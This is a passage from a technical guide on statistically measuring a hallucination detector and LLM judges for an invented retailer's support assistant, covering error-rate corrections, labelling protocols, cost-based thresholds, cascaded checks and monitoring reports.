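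*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference, from the previous section, has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a judge that has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate and labels unlimited traffic. The formulas include those for a tuned version of prediction-powered inference that shrinks the judge's contribution. Every method gets the same number of randomly drawn human labels.

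| Method | Variance, relative to human labels alone |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.1 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.73 |

Only the tuned version does better than ignoring the judge's labels, and it does so by giving them less than a third of their full weight.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for a different reason: unlike prediction-powered inference, it stays valid under label shift, when only the prevalence differs between the human-labelled set and the traffic. If the team used its half-hallucinated 400-answer test as the human-labelled set, prediction-powered inference would put the prevalence at 6.9%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 1%. But the test and the traffic differ in more than prevalence, because the test's hallucinations are obvious and the judge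 will probably miss a smaller share of them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler measured a judge's quality by *s* − *f*, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3. Gemma 4 showed a similar gap as a judge, so a shared model family doesn't explain it. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both answering models, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong one with high confidence. The retailer's team should therefore measure its judge's error rates again whenever it changes the assistant's model.

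Two other papers use the same error rates differently. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the target instead of the estimate, so to test whether prevalence is below 1%, the retailer's team would check whether the judge marks fewer than 2.88% of answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to fit the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, from a few human labels and many judge labels. Both methods still depend on knowing the false positive rate accurately.

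To correct recall, the team also has to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction separately to flagged and unflagged answers, using each group's own error rates. In the example with shared errors, the labeller wrongly marks as hallucinations 24% of the sound answers that the detector flags, but only 0.8% of those it doesn't. With these rates, the correction recovers the true 510 catches and 490 misses. Using the overall rate of 2% for both groups instead gives about 1,750 catches and −750 misses, a recall of 175%.

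### How well people agree

Human labels have errors too. Three trained annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59 on the real conversations that Ren and colleagues collected. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotators marked about 31% of the answers, as in the finished dataset, a kappa of 0.59 means that any two of them agreed on roughly 82% of the answers. That level of agreement would be far too low for a team measuring a prevalence of 1%, although those annotators had no help pages to check against.

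Kappa also depends on prevalence. Two labellers with 90% sensitivity, a 2% false positive rate and independent errors would have a kappa of 0.78 on the retailer's balanced test. On live traffic, their kappa would fall to 0.27, even though they would agree on 96% of answers. A more useful figure is the share of one labeller's marked answers that the other also marked, which would be only about 30% on live traffic.

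The 90% sensitivity may be an overestimate, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images contained them, the students missed 51% of those images on average. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, since voting amplifies an error that most voters make. Reading support answers is a different task, but it can be just as monotonous.

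Voting works better when most reviewers are right. Compared with using a single reviewer at Pinterest, taking the majority label of three human reviewers lowered the false positive rate by 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points and raised sensitivity by about 3 points. For the retailer, the same reduction in the false positive rate would remove most of the labeller's false positives.

### A labelling protocol

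The retailer's team could label its live answers as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a hallucination, with examples of doubtful cases. The definition should cover harmless advice such as "keep your receipt" and answers that admit to not knowing the delivery charge but then guess it.
2. Give labellers the evidence the assistant had, including the help pages as they stood that day and the whole conversation. For each mark, the labeller copies out the offending statement and either quotes the passage that contradicts it or notes that no page covers it.
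3. Hide the detector's verdict and score, and shuffle flagged and unflagged answers together. A labeller who knows that the detector flagged an answer may look harder for a fault or simply defer to it.
4. Mix in answers with known labels, about half of them hallucinated, and tell labellers afterwards whether they were right. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues found that such balanced feedback reduced misses, though it also increased false alarms.
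5. Have a second person read every marked answer and a random sample of the unmarked ones, without seeing the first label. A third person settles disagreements.
6. Allow the label "undecidable" for answers that the evidence can't settle, such as a statement about a parcel whose tracking record has expired.

Without an "undecidable" label, labelers have to guess, and their guesses then look like firm judgements. With the label, the team can calculate its results twice, counting undecidable answers first as sound and then as hallucinated. Suppose 500 of the answers previously labeled sound are really undecidable, and the detector flags 200 of them. Prevalence then rises from 1% in the first calculation to 1.5% in the second, and recall falls from 0.51 to 0.47.

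### Why the second reader needs unmarked answers too

Re-reading the marked answers takes little work and removes most false positives. In the earlier sample of 500 flagged and 1,000 unflagged answers, the first reader would mark about 76 answers, 29 of them wrongly. About 20 of the wrong marks would be on unflagged answers, where each label represents 95 answers, so they would add almost 1,900 nonexistent misses to the monthly estimate. A second reader with the same error rates and independent errors would confirm, on average, fewer than one of the 29. Re-reading also makes the extra false alarms from balanced feedback tolerable.

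But if the second reader sees only the answers that the first reader marked as hallucinated, labels can change only from hallucinated to sound, and the hallucinations that the first reader missed are never corrected. Even with a perfect second reader, the retailer would measure a prevalence of 0.9% instead of 1% if the first reader missed a tenth of the hallucinations, and 0.5% if the first reader missed half.

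The effect on measured recall depends on which hallucinations the first reader misses. If the reader and the detector miss them independently, measured recall is still 0.51. More likely, both overlook subtle errors, such as a dropped condition in the returns policy. If the first reader missed 100 hallucinations and the detector missed the same 100, measured recall would be 510/900, or 0.57. If the first reader missed 500, including all 490 that the detector missed, measured recall would be 1.0.

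Zhang, Wang and Lei used a one-sided check in one batch. Reviewers raised 147 suspected defects, and a second reviewer, whose task was to refute them, confirmed 85. The check makes those 85 more credible, but it can't show how many defects the first reviewers missed.

Re-reading only the answers where the label and the detector disagree would be worse. Every corrected label would then match the detector's output, so the detector's score could only go up.

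Checking unmarked answers is slow because a second reader must read many of them to find a few missed hallucinations. In the sample of 1,500, the first reader would leave about 449 flagged answers and about 975 unflagged ones unmarked. Those 449 should contain about five missed hallucinations, and the 975 should contain one at most. The team can learn something about the first reader's sensitivity from the flagged group if it weights the results as in the previous section. Even if a second reading of all 975 unflagged answers found no hallucinations, there could still be almost 300 a month that both the detector and the first reader miss.

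## Setting the threshold and repeating the measurement

The retailer's detector has so far used an arbitrary threshold of 0.5. Once the team has labelled live answers across the range of scores, it can set the threshold by comparing what a flag costs with what it saves. A hallucination here is an unsupported statement unless a study defines it otherwise. All the retailer's figures are invented.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

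Suppose a hallucinated answer that reaches a customer costs the retailer €20 on average. Having someone read a flagged answer before it goes out costs €1. Blocking the answer sends the customer to a member of staff, which costs €5. The retailer pays for the review or the block even when the flag is a false alarm.

By the cost rule given earlier, a flag pays for itself only if the chance that the answer is hallucinated exceeds the cost of the flag divided by the harm prevented. That break-even point is 1/20, or 5%, for review and 5/20, or 25%, for blocking. It applies to the answers that a lower threshold would add, not to all flags taken together:

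| Threshold | Flags a month | Hallucinated answers caught | Hallucinated share of the added flags | Saving from review | Saving from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 120 | 40% | €2,100 | €900 |
| 0.7 | 1,500 | 300 | 15% | €4,500 | −€1,500 |
| 0.5 | 5,460 | 510 | 5.3% | €4,740 | −€17,100 |
| 0.3 | 14,914 | 902 | 4.1% | €3,126 | −€56,530 |

A threshold of 0.5 is the best of the four for review. At 0.3, overall precision would still be above the break-even point, at 6%, but reviewing the 9,454 added flags would cost more than it saved. The 0.5 threshold is only slightly better than 0.7, because the team would review 3,960 more answers to save another €240.

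The detector's score isn't a probability. Answers that score between 0.5 and 0.7 are hallucinated only about 5% of the time, so the team has to estimate the shares in the table from labels. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes calibrated probabilities and reviewers who never make mistakes, and recommends checking calibration before choosing a threshold. The assumption about reviewers matters here too, because if the retailer's reviewers overlooked one hallucination in ten, a threshold of 0.7 would save more (€3,900) than a threshold of 0.5 (€3,720).

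The best threshold also depends on when staff review flagged answers, since a customer in a live chat may not wait for a reviewer. If staff read flagged answers only after customers have received them, and a correction undoes half the harm, the break-even point rises to 10% and the best threshold is 0.7. Blocking stops an answer before the customer sees it, but at these costs it makes sense only above 0.9.

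Logging a flag uses almost no resources, but it doesn't by itself stop a hallucination from reaching the user. The team should log the score of every answer, flagged or not, because it needs the low scores for stratified sampling and for trying out other thresholds later.

### When reviewers can't read every flag

Reading 5,460 flagged answers a month at three minutes each takes 273 hours. If the retailer can spare only 75 hours, its staff can read 1,500 answers. Raising the threshold to 0.7 flags exactly that many and catches 300 hallucinated answers. If staff instead kept the threshold at 0.5 and read flagged answers in order of arrival until time ran out, they would catch about 140.

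Answers can also be ranked for review by review value instead of by score. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, calculate this by multiplying the estimated risk that an answer is wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could repair it, then dividing by the cost of review. They compared this ranking with ranking by risk on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them with planted errors, and selected 144 answers for review with each. Almost all the answers selected were wrong in both cases, but ranking by review value found about 102 errors that a simple rule could correct from the evidence, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk.

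Despite the gain, the review-value ranking selected none of the 60 answers that distorted the scope of a claim, though it selected nearly all the wrong numbers. This would matter to the retailer because many of its subtle errors, such as a dropped condition in the returns policy, distort scope. The severity-weighted total of unreviewed errors also went up. Park and colleagues assigned the repairability and impact values themselves, without testing human reviewers.

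### Which answers to set the threshold on

A threshold tuned on the weakened-prompt test can look safer than it is. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raised the threshold of detectors that read a Llama model's internal activations from 0.1 to 0.9. Recall stayed above 0.83 for hallucinations whose activations differ clearly from those of true answers, but fell from 0.697 to 0.433 for hallucinations whose activations overlap with those of true answers. If the retailer's obvious errors behave like the first kind, a test that is 80% obvious errors will make the loss of recall from raising the threshold look small.

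Estimating the false positive rate at each threshold requires enough sound answers. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-generated ideas in long documents, sets its thresholds on 80,000 human-written texts and accepts a threshold only if at least 25 false positives are expected there. By that rule, the retailer would need 500 sound answers for its 5% rate at 0.5, about 2,100 for the 1.2% rate at 0.7, and nearly 14,000 for the 0.18% rate at 0.9. Even when 25 false positives are expected, chance can easily produce 16 or 35. Counting the flags at each threshold, by contrast, requires no labels.

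### A second check on the flagged answers

A slower and more careful check, such as a strong language model with the full help pages, may be too expensive to run on 100,000 answers but affordable on 5,460. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones:

| | Detector alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 510 | 459 |
| Sound answers flagged | 4,950 | about 248 |
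| Precision | 9.3% | 65% |
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Reviewers now have about 707 answers to read instead of 5,460. The second check can lower recall but cannot raise it, because it is not run on the 490 hallucinated answers that the detector passed.

The team can recover recall by lowering the detector's threshold. At 0.3, the detector would send 14,914 answers to the second check. If the second check's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 1,510 of those answers, 812 of them hallucinated, for a precision of 54% and a recall of 0.81. These figures are probably optimistic, since hallucinations that the detector scores low are likely to be hard for the second check to catch as well.

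A second stage can also improve detection too little to justify its added cost and delay. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), a language model reviewed 31% of 12,439 cases from an automatic malware detector. The average cost per case roughly doubled and the average delay rose from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, but the F1 score rose by only 0.004.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

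The 5% is the share of false flags that survive the second check. The team can't estimate it by running the second check on ordinary sound answers, because the first check flags the sound answers that look most like hallucinations. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes the same effect in chains of checks. Mistakes that get past the early checks are more likely to get past later ones too, so adding checks eventually stops helping.

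In the retailer's case, 3,168 of the 4,950 false flags are on answers with harmless advice such as "keep your receipt". If the second check also tends to treat such advice as unsupported and keeps 60% of these flags, along with 5% of the rest, about 1,990 false flags remain. Precision is then 19% instead of 65%. A clearer instruction about advice would help more here than a third check. Hallucinations that both checks miss don't lower recall further, because the first check has already missed them.

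Having three judges vote on each flag has the same weakness. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) calculates that a majority vote cuts a 15% error rate to 5.7% if the judges are independent, but only to 11.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. These are modelled figures, and the first seems to leave out the case where all three judges are wrong. Including that case would raise it to 6.1%. The review found no study that had measured the risk of correlated errors in practice.

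Some systems save money by sending only a cheap judge's uncertain verdicts to a more expensive judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found little benefit in this. The expensive judge would have corrected few of the cheap judge's confident errors, and the cheap judge was seldom right where the expensive one was wrong. In each test set, the combination had an advantage over the expensive judge alone in at most 14 cases.

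### HaluGate's two stages

HaluGate is a hallucination detector from the team behind vLLM Semantic Router, open-source software that directs requests to different language models. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, the announcement, describes two stages:

1. A small classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether the answer needs fact-checking. A request for a poem skips everything that follows.
2. A second model marks each token of the answer that the retrieved documents or tool results don't support, and joins neighbouring tokens into passages. An entailment classifier then compares each passage with the source. It labels the passage a contradiction or merely unsupported, or drops it as a false alarm if the source supports it.

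The entailment step is the second check as defined above, because the first stage looks only at the question. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), the project's paper, counts this step as a separate third stage.

The vLLM team ran its own test of the first stage and reports 96.4% accuracy on validation data. It also gives an F1 score of 59% for the token detector alone, but that number probably comes from *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) and not from a test of HaluGate. vLLM credits the detector in that paper as its inspiration, and the paper reports an F1 score of 58.9% for it on RAGTruth, with a precision of 65% and a recall of 54%. This scoring is strict because the detector has to mark the right characters. When Kovács and Recski scored whole answers, the same model had a precision of 80% and a recall of 78%.

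Neither vLLM source gives precision or recall for the whole pipeline, and the paper lists accuracy on standard benchmarks as still in preparation. No published figure therefore supports the announcement's claim that the entailment step supplies precision. All three models are built on ModernBERT. Kim and colleagues found that language models with a common base share more errors, and this may also be true of these smaller classifiers.

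The added delay is 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 at the 99th percentile, again by vLLM's own measurement. Both totals are sums of the components' figures. The delay is longer for long sources, and the detector alone takes about 365 milliseconds on 16,000 tokens. vLLM estimates that a GPT-4 judge takes two to five seconds and costs one to three cents per request. The retailer would therefore pay $1,000 to $3,000 a month to judge every answer, or about $55 to $164 to judge just the 5,460 flags.

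vLLM also says that skipping the 35% of queries that aren't factual yields a "72.2% efficiency gain", but skipping 35% of queries should save about 35% of the detector's runs. The retailer would save less still, because nearly all its customers ask factual questions.

An operator can set HaluGate to block a flagged answer, add a warning to its text, attach the warning as metadata, or only log it. Other software can use the metadata to send answers to a review queue. The paper recommends logging alone for monitoring and for calibrating the threshold.

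### Why a better application can make the detector look worse

Suppose the retailer rewrites its help pages and the share of hallucinated answers falls from 1% to 0.2%. In 100,000 answers, the unchanged detector now catches 102 of the 200 hallucinated ones and wrongly flags 4,990 of the 99,800 sound ones, so its precision falls from 9.3% to 2.0%. Reviewers who used to find one real hallucination in every 11 flags now find one in every 50, and may conclude that the detector is broken.

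The number of flags drops only from 5,460 to 5,092. Reviewing them now costs €5,092 and prevents €2,040 of harm. Of the four thresholds in the earlier table, only 0.9 still saves money, about €275 a month. A fivefold improvement in the application therefore moves the best threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

Recall may also fall if the new pages prevent more of the obvious errors than of the subtle ones. If all 200 remaining hallucinations were subtle, the detector would catch 80 of them, and precision would be 1.6%.

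Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes on Gemma 3 12B's activations to train it to make fewer false claims, then measured the detector again on the retrained model. In validation, the probe that classified claims as true or false had an AUC of 0.94. On the retrained model's answers, with the threshold fixed at 0.7, the monitoring system had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so it missed 44% of the false claims. Few people would have expected that miss rate from the AUC alone. The size of the drop is unclear, because an AUC covers every threshold and because the second test used claims located by another probe instead of by the grading model.

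### Changes that call for a new measurement

| Change | What it can alter | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Which errors remain, and what sound answers look like | A new instruction to add friendly advice multiplies false alarms |
| Model | How often it hallucinates and how subtly; the activations a probe reads | The new model invents fewer charges but still drops conditions |
| Documents | Which questions lack an answer, and how much text the detector must compare | One long page replaces six short ones |
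| Users | The mix of questions | The shop opens in Norway, and customers ask about customs duty |

A team also needs a new measurement when it changes the detector, its threshold or the labelling rules, or adds a processing step between the model and the customer. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed 346 planted hallucinations through a chain of four AI agents that researched, analysed, wrote and reviewed a text. A GPT-4o judge detected 72.0% of them after the first agent and 50.9% after the last. A team that adds a model to polish the assistant's wording should therefore expect recall to change, even if the polishing introduces no errors.

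The retailer can pool its monthly samples as long as the system doesn't change between them. Pooling samples from before and after a change would average the results of two different systems. Three months with 500 flagged and 1,000 unflagged labels each would contain about 15 misses instead of five, which would narrow the interval for recall from 32–75% to roughly 40–65%.

### What the weakened-prompt test is still good for

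The 400 labelled answers can't replace these measurements, but the team can keep using them for three routine jobs.

Once a week, the team can send an obvious hallucination, such as an invented delivery charge, through the live detector and check that someone receives an alert. This test would have exposed the disconnected quality gate in the food-ordering study.

After any change to the detector, the team can rerun it on all 400 answers and compare each verdict with the previous one. Suppose a new version of the judge's instructions changes the verdict on ten of the obvious hallucinations, with eight newly missed and two newly caught. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. This result doesn't prove that the new version is worse, but the team should read the eight missed answers before releasing it. If the retailer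 changes the assistant's model, the team should generate new test answers.

A company can also plant test cases in its monitoring pipeline. Each month, software adds copies of 50 hallucinated and 50 sound answers to the stream that the detector reads, after the point where real answers go out, so customers don't see the planted ones. Reviewers aren't told which answers were planted. Suppose the detector flags 42 of the hallucinated answers, 30 of those reach the review queue, and reviewers confirm 27. The largest loss is the 12 answers that disappear between the detector and the queue, which the company couldn't find by sampling the queue alone.

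Planted answers need a hidden mark so that the team can leave them out of its statistics. Otherwise the 42 extra correct flags would raise the measured precision from 9.3% to 10.0%. Planted answers also have to stay out of any answer cache. vLLM Semantic Router, for example, caches answers after the hallucination check, so in a similar system a planted answer could later reach a customer who asks the same question.

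### A model report

The retailer's report for one month could look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What counts | Whole answers with at least one statement that the help pages of that day don't support |
| Versions | Identifiers for the prompt, assistant model, help pages and detector, none of which changed during the month |
| Source of the positives | 52 natural hallucinations from live traffic, 47 flagged and 5 unflagged; no induced ones |
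| Prevalence | 0.99% (0.7% to 1.6%) |
| Sampling design | 500 of 5,460 flagged answers and 1,000 of 94,540 unflagged answers, drawn at random and weighted by group size |
| Labeller | One trained reader who didn't see the detector's verdict; a second read all marked answers and a sample of the unmarked ones; a third settled disagreements |
| Threshold | 0.5, for review before sending; no second check |
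| Precision | 9.4% (7% to 12%) |
| Recall | 52% (32% to 75%) |
| False positive rate | 5.0% (4.8% to 5.1%) |
| Not covered by the intervals | Errors in the labels |
| Weakened-prompt test | 152 of 160 obvious and 16 of 40 subtle hallucinations flagged; used only to check for changes in the detector |

The interval for recall is wide, but it excludes the 0.84 that the team measured with a weakened prompt.
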